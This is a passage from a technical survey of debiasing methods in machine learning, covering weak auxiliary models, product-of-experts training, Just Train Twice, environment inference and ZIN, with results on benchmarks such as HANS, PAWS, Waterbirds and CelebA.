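The losses in performance were larger on QQP. With reweighting and no annealing, the F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) rose from 17.6 to 69.9 on PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases. It fell from 48.7 to 43.7 on PAWS pairs that are paraphrases, and from 87.9 to 75.7 on paraphrases in QQP itself. Some of the improvement on PAWS may therefore come from the main model predicting "paraphrase" less often.

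A method that targets no particular bias might also generalise better to other data. Utama and colleagues trained main models on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested them on four other inference datasets. The model that targeted word overlap scored more than a point higher than ordinary training on two of the datasets and about half a point lower on the other two. The small-sample version scored higher than ordinary training on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

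### Limiting the model's size

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh and colleagues give the auxiliary model all the training data but few parameters. It is a two-layer TinyBERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model, BERT-base. Trained on MNLI, the TinyBERT scores 67% on that dataset. On HANS, it scores 99.8% on examples where word overlap gives the right answer and 0.4% where it doesn't, so it relies almost completely on overlap.

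They also hand-sorted 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, TinyBERT predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. In one example, the premise is that Jon stood in silence and the hypothesis is that he didn't say anything. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but TinyBERT predicted "contradiction".

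Two biases that researchers had already described account for 86% of these errors. This is good evidence that a weak model can expose known biases without help, although Sanh's team sorted the errors by the biases they already knew. They noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to push TinyBERT towards "contradiction", but did not follow this up. The most confident errors may not resemble the rest. A model that is right 67% of the time would get about 130,000 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples wrong, and many of those may be difficult examples. Sanh's team also mapped the confident errors onto an earlier classification of training examples and found that they fell in a region known to contain many wrong labels.

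The main model trains in a product of experts with the frozen TinyBERT. A second version adds the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3, which has a similar effect to annealing. The table gives averages over six runs, with the 2019 word-overlap method for comparison:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, overlap right | HANS, overlap wrong | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% |
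| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |
| BERT, word overlap known in advance | 83.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% |

The last three rows have nearly the same average, but the scores behind it differ. The product of experts gains 30 points where overlap misleads and loses 17 where it helps. Much of the difference between these methods is in how readily the main model answers "entailment", which the average doesn't show.

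*UNMASK* (2026) found no such loss. A product of experts raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%, and accuracy stayed above 97% on examples where overlap gives the right answer. On examples where overlap gives the wrong answer, the gains depended on the type of overlap. Accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3% when the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, though results varied widely between runs. It rose only from 1.4% to 15.3%, far below chance, when the hypothesis repeats a continuous stretch of the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".

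The approach worked less well on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. The challenge set adds a distracting sentence to each passage. The product of experts gained one point on the challenge set but lost more than five on SQuAD itself. With the ordinary training loss added, the gain was about three points and the drop about two. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had learned more of what is useful for this task, so steering the main model away from everything TinyBERT had learned did harm.

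### How weak the model should be

Increasing the size of the auxiliary model at first makes the main model more robust, but then makes it much less accurate overall. Sanh and colleagues tried auxiliary models with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the size increased, the main model did better on the HANS examples where word overlap misleads, while its MNLI accuracy fell slightly and then steeply. With the largest auxiliary model, the main model was right on 97% of those HANS examples but on only 3% of the ones where overlap helps. Its MNLI accuracy was 28%, below the one third expected from guessing.

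The product of experts explains the collapse. A stronger auxiliary model confidently solves more examples, so the main model learns mostly from the auxiliary model's confident errors. The main model reduces its loss on those examples by giving low probability to whatever the auxiliary model predicts. If the auxiliary model has learned the task, the main model therefore learns to give low probability to correct answers.

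Utama's team guards against this by aiming for 60% to 70% accuracy, and TinyBERT's 67% falls in the same range. That target suits MNLI, but for a new task nobody knows in advance how accurate a model can be using shortcuts alone, so no score can guarantee that an auxiliary model has learned the bias and not the task.

### Training a small and a large model together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, had the same problem. They first trained a smaller model alone, froze it and combined it with a larger one, as in their 2019 method for known biases. This always worked poorly and sometimes gave results close to chance. They had picked small models that performed well on their own, and suspected that these had learned far more than the bias.

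Their solution is to train both models at once, so that the larger one can take over the complex patterns before the smaller one learns them. If $f_h$ is the output of the high-capacity model, $f_l$ that of the low-capacity model and $p_y$ the frequency of each label, the combined prediction and the loss are

$$\hat y^{e} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log f_h + \log f_l + \log p_y), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y^{e}, y) + w\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat y^{l}, y)$$

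Here $\hat y^{l}$ is the small model's own prediction. Either model could learn simple patterns, but the second term rewards the small one for learning them. Only the large model can represent the complex patterns well. The small model is discarded after training.

This incentive alone doesn't stop both models from learning the same shortcut, so Clark and colleagues also push the models to be independent of each other once the label is fixed. They require each model's output to be the best prediction it can make alone, before the two are multiplied. Suppose all three labels are equally common overall, and the word "nobody" makes a contradiction 90% likely and the other two labels 5% likely each. If both models use this clue, their product counts it twice and puts the probability of a contradiction at 99.4%, which raises the expected loss on such sentences from 0.39 to 0.58. Training can reduce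 the loss by removing the clue from one of the models. In practice, the method fits a small linear classifier to each model's outputs in every batch, which makes training BERT take about 1.3 times as long.

For MNLI, the small model was a bag-of-words network, which ignores word order. Clark and colleagues tested the result on HANS and on MNLI Hard, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong:

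| Training of the large model | MNLI Hard | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 61.0% | 84.3% |
| Joint, without the independence step | 77.2% | 64.3% | 83.4% |
| Joint, with the independence step | 77.6% | 64.4% | 83.3% |
| Hypothesis-only bias known in advance | 79.8% | 62.2% | 76.9% |

Joint training lowers MNLI accuracy by only a point, but it improves HANS accuracy less than the other two methods do. The independence step makes little difference here but made far more in visual question answering, where models learn to answer from the wording of a question without using the picture. Accuracy on a challenge set was 57.7% with ordinary training, 59.1% with joint training alone and 68.4% with the independence step added. A method that was given the bias in advance reached 70.3%.

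Clark's team tuned the method on examples from the same source as the challenge sets, which requires knowing the bias. To limit this problem, they used $w = 0.2$ for every task and did no tuning on HANS. The method did not work at all with two models of equal size, often giving worse results than ordinary training. The small model must still be weaker than the large one, though it no longer has to be weak enough to train alone.

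Some simple patterns are worth keeping. For example, a question beginning with "How many" calls for a number. For tasks with such patterns, Clark and colleagues used the small model to rule out answers to which it assigned extremely low probability, and the large model to choose among the rest. This added about two points in visual question answering.

### Whether the main model uses the same shortcuts

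All these methods reduce the influence of examples the weak model solves. This makes sense if an ordinarily trained main model would solve them through the same shortcut. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested that assumption on MNLI and on FEVER, a dataset in which models decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. They compared an ordinarily trained BERT, the main model, with two weak models: TinyBERT and a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or the claim. Each comparison used the examples that both the main model and the weak model classified correctly.

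For each example they removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and measured how far the model's score for the right answer fell:

$$e_f(x_j) = f(x)_y - f(x \setminus x_j)_y$$

This gives each model a list of numbers that measure how much it relies on each token. Amirkhani and Pilehvar compared the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if both models rely on the same tokens in the same proportions. Suppose removing each of three words lowers the weak model's score by 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2, and the main model's by 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The similarity is then 0.44, because the weak model depends mainly on one word and the main model on all three.

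The threshold for "different" was set using 1,000 examples that two people had judged by hand. Their judgments agreed closely with the cosine similarity. But they based them on the same removal scores, so this agreement doesn't confirm that the scores capture why a model gave its answer.

On MNLI, the main model relied on different tokens from the weak model in 32% of the examples both classified correctly, whichever weak model it was compared with. On FEVER, the share was around a third for the claim-only model and close to half for TinyBERT. In one MNLI example, the weak model classified a sentence as a contradiction mainly because of the word "never". The main model also relied on the verb "worked" in both sentences, which is relevant evidence.

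TinyBERT and the main model were both right on 62% of the MNLI examples. If the training set behaves like this validation set, about 79,000 of its 392,702 examples lose influence even though the main model handles them differently from TinyBERT. Amirkhani and Pilehvar call this an unnecessary waste of data. They argue that containing a shortcut is not enough to make an example biased, because bias depends on how a model treats the example. The main model mostly relied on the same cues as the weak one when the right answer was "contradiction", but much less often when it was "entailment". They therefore suggest that how much influence an example loses should also depend on its class.

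Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one about waste. They didn't train a main model with the discount removed from those examples, so they haven't shown that removing it would help. As they acknowledge, a main model that relies on different words may be using a different bias. The model may also combine the shortcut with better evidence, as in the "never" example, and still fail when the shortcut misleads. Outside the FEVER comparison with TinyBERT, the assumption held in about two thirds of the cases.

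*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined main models trained with both kinds of weak auxiliary model and found that stronger debiasing left more information about the bias in their internal representations. A main model can apparently stop acting on a shortcut but still detect it.

Because a separate weak model can behave differently from the main one, some methods take the signal from the main model itself. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) build the biased model from the main model's shallow layers and train both together. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) train a small classifier on the main model's internal representations to predict whether the main model will answer correctly. If the classifier can predict the main model's success or failure without knowing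 the right answer, they assume that the main model used a shortcut and give the example less weight.

Orgad and Belinkov tested this on social biases, with modest results. When BERT classified the sentiment of tweets, the gap in its true positive rates between two dialects, a proxy for race, fell from 0.267 to 0.240. A version that used the dialect labels reduced the gap to 0.124. When the task was to predict people's occupations from their biographies, the gap in true positive rates between genders did not shrink. Some other fairness measures improved, but accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6%.

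### One detector for each class

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, kept the separate weak model and tried to make it better at identifying biased examples. They attribute some of its mistakes to the requirement that a classifier's probabilities sum to one. A weak model that associates negation with contradiction and shared words with entailment may predict "neutral" by elimination when a sentence pair has neither feature. If that prediction is correct, the example counts as biased even though it contains no shortcut to that answer.

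Their method replaces the single three-way classifier with three yes-or-no classifiers the size of TinyBERT, called bias experts, one for each label. Let $q$ be the probability that an ordinary TinyBERT gives to an example's right label. Training weights each example of an expert's own class by $q^{\alpha}$ and every other example by $(1-q)^{\alpha}$. The contradiction expert therefore gives more weight to contradictions that are easy for TinyBERT and to other examples that are hard for it, which keeps it from learning the shortcuts to the other labels. For MNLI, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the effect is mild. A contradiction with a $q$ of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a $q$ of 0.1 gets 0.63.

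A softmax turns the three outputs into one set of probabilities, which enters a product of experts with the ordinary loss added, as in *Learning from others' mistakes*. Jeon and colleagues compared the results with the earlier methods, pairing each dataset with its challenge set:

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 63.1% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
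| Small sample, reweighting with annealing | 82.3% | 69.7% | 87.1% | 65.5% | 85.2% | 57.4% |
| TinyBERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 67.9% | 84.8% | 65.7% | 88.0% | 46.4% |
| Main model's shallow layers | 83.2% | 71.2% | – | – | 90.2% | 46.5% |
| Bias experts | 82.7% | 72.6% | 85.6% | 68.1% | 86.8% | 58.1% |

The bias experts did best on all three challenge sets. The margin on PAWS is small, as one would expect from a task with only two classes. All the PAWS scores remain below the roughly 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

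The improvement on HANS seems to come from the yes-or-no classifiers. When Jeon's team replaced them with three ordinary weak models, the score was 68.5%, so using three models instead of one is not enough to produce the improvement. With yes-or-no classifiers but no special weights, the score was 70.0%. Most of the gain was in the half of HANS where overlap misleads, but the main model was still right on only 26.4% of the examples there whose hypothesis repeats a stretch of the premise.

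Training the experts for less time raises the main model's accuracy on MNLI but lowers it on HANS. After 10,000 steps of expert training, the main model scored 83.3% on MNLI and 71.0% on HANS. This matches the TinyBERT method on MNLI and beats it by three points on HANS, so the better detector can improve HANS accuracy without sacrificing MNLI accuracy.

Neither the yes-or-no classifiers nor the weights directly address Amirkhani and Pilehvar's objection, because detecting shortcuts better still doesn't show whether the main model would have used them. The weights also add a setting, $\alpha$, which ranges from 0.01 for FEVER to 0.3 for QQP. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a way to choose such settings without using information about the bias.

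## Just Train Twice and the group labels it still needs

The methods described so far all have settings that someone must choose, such as how long to train the auxiliary model or how much weight to give its errors. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reduced the label-free scheme to two rounds of ordinary training and measured how much the result depends on these choices. Choosing the settings without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 percentage points on Waterbirds and by 40 on CelebA. Later work showed that other methods have the same problem, because training data alone is not enough to identify which feature is spurious.

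### Two rounds of training

Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data. It then collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, which form the error set $E$. In the second round it trains the main model on the same data, but counts each example in the error set $\lambda$ times:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\, \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

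The auxiliary model has the same architecture as the main model and needs no special loss. It stays biased only because its training is short. If trained for long enough, a large network would fit every training example and leave the error set empty.

For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used 60 passes in the first round and a $\lambda$ of 100. They report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data, which makes it possible to estimate what the weighting does. Apart from the 56 waterbirds on land, the numbers below are approximate:

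| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images per pass after weighting | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,500 | 4 | 3,900 | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,060 | 136 | 14,500 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on water | 180 | 68 | 6,900 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 | 1% | 16% |

After the weighting, waterbirds outnumber landbirds on both backgrounds, so a classifier that used only the background could do no better than always answering "waterbird". Its accuracy would fall from 95% to 64%.

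More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model gets them wrong because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the full error set with a random one from the same group still gave 86%. JTT therefore depends much more on the mix of groups in the error set than on the individual images.

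Some of JTT's benefit comes from correcting an imbalance between classes. This is clearest on CivilComments, where a model has to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as "Muslim" or "female". Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, while non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. The first model's errors therefore depended mostly on class and little on identity. Liu's team notes that balancing the two classes works about as well on this dataset as group DRO.

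### Results with tuned settings

The table compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets. For MNLI, the spurious feature is a negation word in the hypothesis. The last two columns give average accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
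| MNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, which uses group labels for every training example. The figure ranges from 48% on MNLI to 95% on CivilComments. MNLI also has the least informative error set, which contains 67% of the worst group. Those examples make up only 2.2% of the set, about twice their share of the training data.

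JTT computes the error set once and keeps it fixed. Liu and colleagues compared this with CVaR DRO, an older method that minimises the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 19% of JTT's error set, while its share of the examples CVaR DRO focused on varied between 1% and 10% during training.

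Just Train Twice also reports results for updating JTT's error set with the main model's own mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes through the training data, but 77.1% with one every 10. The paper leaves the explanation open, but a likely reason is that examples leave the set once the main model has learned them, so training stops counteracting the bias.

### Group labels in the validation set

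The best settings differ greatly between datasets. The first round took 60 passes on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and two on each of the text datasets, and $\lambda$ was 100, 50 and 6 respectively. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high with 40 to 60 passes but dropped with many more or many fewer.

Liu and colleagues chose these settings, along with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This requires a group label for every validation example. To see how much the labels matter, they also chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which requires only class labels. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test set:

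| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without validation group labels, all three methods do worse on both datasets than ordinary training tuned with them. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, which let a network memorise its training data. It also works against JTT's purpose, since ordinary training has higher average accuracy than JTT on all four datasets.

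Ordinary training also seems to benefit from group labels. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 72.6% in the Just Train Twice paper, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The difference probably comes from using group labels to choose the training settings and when to stop.

A small number of labels is often enough. JTT still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set (993 images), slightly more than with the full set.

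Labelling 119 images takes little work, but somebody has to know what to label. The designers of the Waterbirds validation set knew about the bias, so they put half of each kind of bird against each background. A random sample of 119 images with the training set's proportions would contain one or two waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a practitioner to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly.

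Group labels also offer no guarantee for groups that nobody has defined. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a limited result about leaving one group out of group DRO. For at least one choice of omitted group, either ordinary training would have protected the remaining groups equally well, or group DRO has a solution that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training. They give the example of COVID-19, where the clinically relevant patient groups changed with new variants and vaccination.

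### Splitting the data by a biased model's errors

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a biased model to divide the training data into parts. Their method, EIIL, builds on invariant learning, which assumes that the data come from several known environments, such as different hospitals or camera locations. Invariant learning looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's internal representation of an example, the requirement for any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

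$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h$$

EIIL is for data without recorded environments. It takes a fixed reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way, and searches for the split that makes this model violate the requirement as much as possible. To measure the violation, it multiplies the model's outputs by a number $w$ and computes how quickly the loss in each environment would change if $w$ moved away from 1:

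$$\max_{q}\; \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1} \right\rVert$$

Here $\tilde\Phi$ is the reference model and $q_i(e)$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$.

Suppose the reference model uses only colour, colour matches the label in 85% of the images, and the model always gives its answer a probability of 0.85. Its confidence then equals its accuracy, so the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero over the whole dataset. The average slope is −0.26 on the images where colour matches the label, because more confidence would lower the loss there, and +1.47 on the rest, where more confidence would raise it. A random split leaves the slope near zero in both environments, but putting the matching and non-matching images into separate environments moves both slopes well away from zero. EIIL therefore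 separates the bias-aligned examples from the bias-conflicting ones. A second model, trained to work in both environments, can't rely on colour, because colour points to the right class in one and the wrong class in the other.

Creager and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. The dataset's designers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 13.8% with ordinary training, 65.5% with invariant learning using the dataset's own environments, and 68.4% with EIIL.

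For the other datasets, they passed the inferred environments to group DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments. Using the true group labels gave 84.6% and 69.8%, respectively.

The results depend on which feature the reference model learns. With 25% of the labels flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so ordinary training learns colour. When Creager's team flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape became the better predictor and the reference model learned shape. EIIL then separated the images by whether their shape matched the label, so the second model learned to avoid shape and failed on data where ordinary training did well. With a hand-built reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every level of label noise.

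On Waterbirds, EIIL found better environments when its reference model was only partly trained, probably because networks learn the background early. Someone still has to decide when to stop training, and Creager and colleagues suggest choosing the reference model with validation data that contain the kind of shift expected in deployment. On CivilComments, they tuned every method by worst-group validation accuracy, so EIIL used group labels on the validation set there, as JTT does.

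### Why the training data cannot identify the bias

The failure under low label noise is an instance of a general problem. Suppose that two features, A and B, each agree with the label 90% of the time, and that half of the data come from each of two places. In one case, A is the feature to use. It agrees with the label 90% of the time in both places, while B is spurious and agrees 100% of the time in the first place and 80% in the second. In the other case, the roles are reversed. If the features' errors are independent of each other within each place, the data look like this:

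| Case | Data | Both agree with the label | Only A agrees | Only B agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is spurious | First place | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| B is spurious | Second place | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| B is spurious | Pooled | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| A is spurious | First place | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| A is spurious | Second place | 72% | 8% | 18% | 2% |
| A is spurious | Pooled | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

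The pooled data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm that doesn't know which place each example came from will learn the same model. In a third place, the spurious feature might agree with the label only 10% of the time. A model that relies on A would then be right 90% of the time there if B is spurious, but only 10% of the time if A is spurious. More training data would not help, because both cases produce the same pooled distribution.

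*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument with two features that agree with the label 75% and 85% of the time, like shape and colour in the two-class Colored MNIST. It also proves more generally that, for any distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, another process with a different set of invariant features could have produced the same distribution. Invariant features here are the direct causes of the label.

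To test existing methods, they built a counterpart to Colored MNIST called MCOLOR. In MCOLOR, the label depends on the colour, and the digit's shape is the spurious feature. The table gives accuracy on test sets where the spurious feature usually points to the wrong label:

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
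| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant learning | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only the method with environment labels did well on both datasets. LfF relied on colour in both and EIIL relied on shape in both, so each did well on only one.

Under the theorem, a label-free method can still succeed on a particular dataset, but only with an assumption beyond the data that selects the right feature. One such assumption is that the bias is easier to learn than the task. If A were a colour and B a shape, a network might learn A first, and LfF would then treat A as spurious, which would be right in one of the two cases. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL, LfF, JTT and *Learning from others' mistakes* all need a first model that relies heavily on the spurious feature, and they call for such assumptions to be discussed more explicitly.

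### Information that can identify it

In the 90% example, knowing which place each example came from would let us tell the two features apart, because only one of them agrees with the label equally often in both places. Lin's team also shows that less direct information can be enough. Their method, ZIN, uses an extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or location of a photograph, and learns to divide the data into environments based on $Z$.

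ZIN needs $Z$ to meet two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a division of the data based on $Z$. Once the invariant features $X_v$ are known, no such division may provide further information about the label:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, however, at least one division must reduce the uncertainty by some positive amount $C$:

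$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C$$

In the case where B is spurious, suppose $Z$ is the place and the two labels are equally common. Knowing A leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, whether or not the place is known. Knowing B alone also leaves 0.47 bits, but knowing both B and the place leaves only 0.36, and this difference from A identifies B as spurious.

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are enough for ZIN to find the invariant features, and that ZIN fails if either is violated. The first condition rules out any division that reveals the label. If one environment contained all the waterbirds, even a good feature would appear unstable. It also rules out assigning every training example to an environment individually, as EIIL does, because such an assignment can encode the labels.

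Lin's team tested ZIN on CelebA with a new task, recognising smiles, in which gender was again the spurious feature. $Z$ consisted of other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one of these annotations, worst-group accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With four it rose to 63.5%, and with seven to 67.3%. Invariant learning with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

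The choice of variable mattered in another experiment, in which a model was trained to recognise types of land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested on data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with location and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues say ZIN did worse with climate because climate itself helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% without using either variable, so its assumption seems to have held on these data. Checking whether a variable is suitable requires some knowledge of how the data came about, but not naming the spurious feature.

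### Methods that avoid group labels in tuning

XRM and uLA, two methods from 2023, aim to remove group labels from tuning as well as training. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) places XRM among methods that infer approximate groups from a model's behaviour or representations, and uLA among those that replace a group-labelled validation set with a proxy or inferred labels.

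Such substitutes save annotation, but Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies. If a method uses only inputs and class labels, its inferred groups depend on an assumption about which feature is spurious. Using the same assumption for validation can hide a mistake. If the inferred groups reflect the task instead of the bias, the validation score will be higher for a main model that avoids the task's own features. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* raises a related concern that groups inferred from model behaviour may not correspond to any real factor such as colour or gender.

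Another option is to tune for the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only class labels. Gourabathina and colleagues used this criterion to compare methods on seven datasets, including GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome. On GRACE, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%, and several methods, including JTT, did substantially worse. A method designed to help the worst group can therefore harm it when its settings are chosen without group labels.

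Their own method, MARLA, makes a smaller change to an ordinarily trained model. It gives more weight to held-out examples where the model assigns a low probability to the correct label, and finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which these examples vary most. It then learns a correction to the model's outputs using only those directions. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It improved on ordinary training by 0.9 points on GRACE and by 6.1 points on MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records.

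### Probing a finished model with gradients

Vitry and colleagues avoid retraining. Their method takes a trained image classifier and a held-out set of images with class labels but no group labels. For each class, it cuts patches from the images the model assigns to that class and breaks down the model's internal activations into a few recurring patterns, called concepts. For the class "waterbird", one concept might respond to feathers and another to open water.

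The method then examines the model's mistakes. For each misclassified image, it computes how the activations $a$ would have to change to reduce the loss $L$, and takes one step in that direction while leaving the model's weights alone:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $d$ is the step size. If the model missed a waterbird standing on land, the step may add the open-water concept, because water would have led the model to the right answer. If the model mistook a landbird on water for a waterbird, the step may remove the open-water concept. The feather concept should change less, because the missed waterbird already has a waterbird's features and the landbird has none to remove.

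Each concept's score is the average of two changes caused by the step: the rise in how often the concept is active in missed images and the fall in how often it is active in false alarms. Suppose the step raises open water's activity from 20% to 90% of missed waterbirds and lowers it from 95% to 30% of false alarms. The rise is 0.70 and the fall is 0.65, so the score is 0.675. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as spurious and subtract them from the activations whenever the model classifies a new image.

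| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Spurious concepts removed | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Same number of random concepts removed | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The scores are far below JTT's, though the Waterbirds comparison is uneven because Vitry's team used a smaller network. On the ten-digit Colored MNIST, removing the concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out set. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape are too entangled in that model to remove one without the other.

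Unlike JTT, the method produces a description of the bias. Each concept comes with the patches that activate it most, and a separate image classifier suggests words for them. On Waterbirds, the suggested words included "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. On CelebA, the concepts showed hair, lips and eye make-up, and none corresponded closely to the gender label. The patches may be too small to capture a feature spread across the whole face.

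The method uses no group labels, but knowledge of the bias influenced its settings. For Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues chose the patch size, the number of concepts and the threshold of 0.55 after using masks that showed where the bird was to check which concepts were mostly background. They reused these settings on CelebA without further tuning, so the ten-point gain there is better evidence of what the method can do when nobody knows the bias.

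## Tests on data where few examples carry the bias

In Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, every training example contains a spurious feature. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that biases in ordinary data are usually weaker and affect far fewer examples. They tested four label-free methods on synthetic data with such biases. All four did worse than ordinary training, even on the bias-conflicting examples that these methods are meant to help with.

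### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang and colleagues describe a dataset bias with two numbers. The first, magnitude, measures how strongly a single spurious feature predicts the labels. It compares the distribution of labels in the whole dataset, $P(y)$, with the distribution among the examples that contain feature $a$:

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

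This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The second number, prevalence, is the share of examples that contain a feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Prv} = \sum_{a:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

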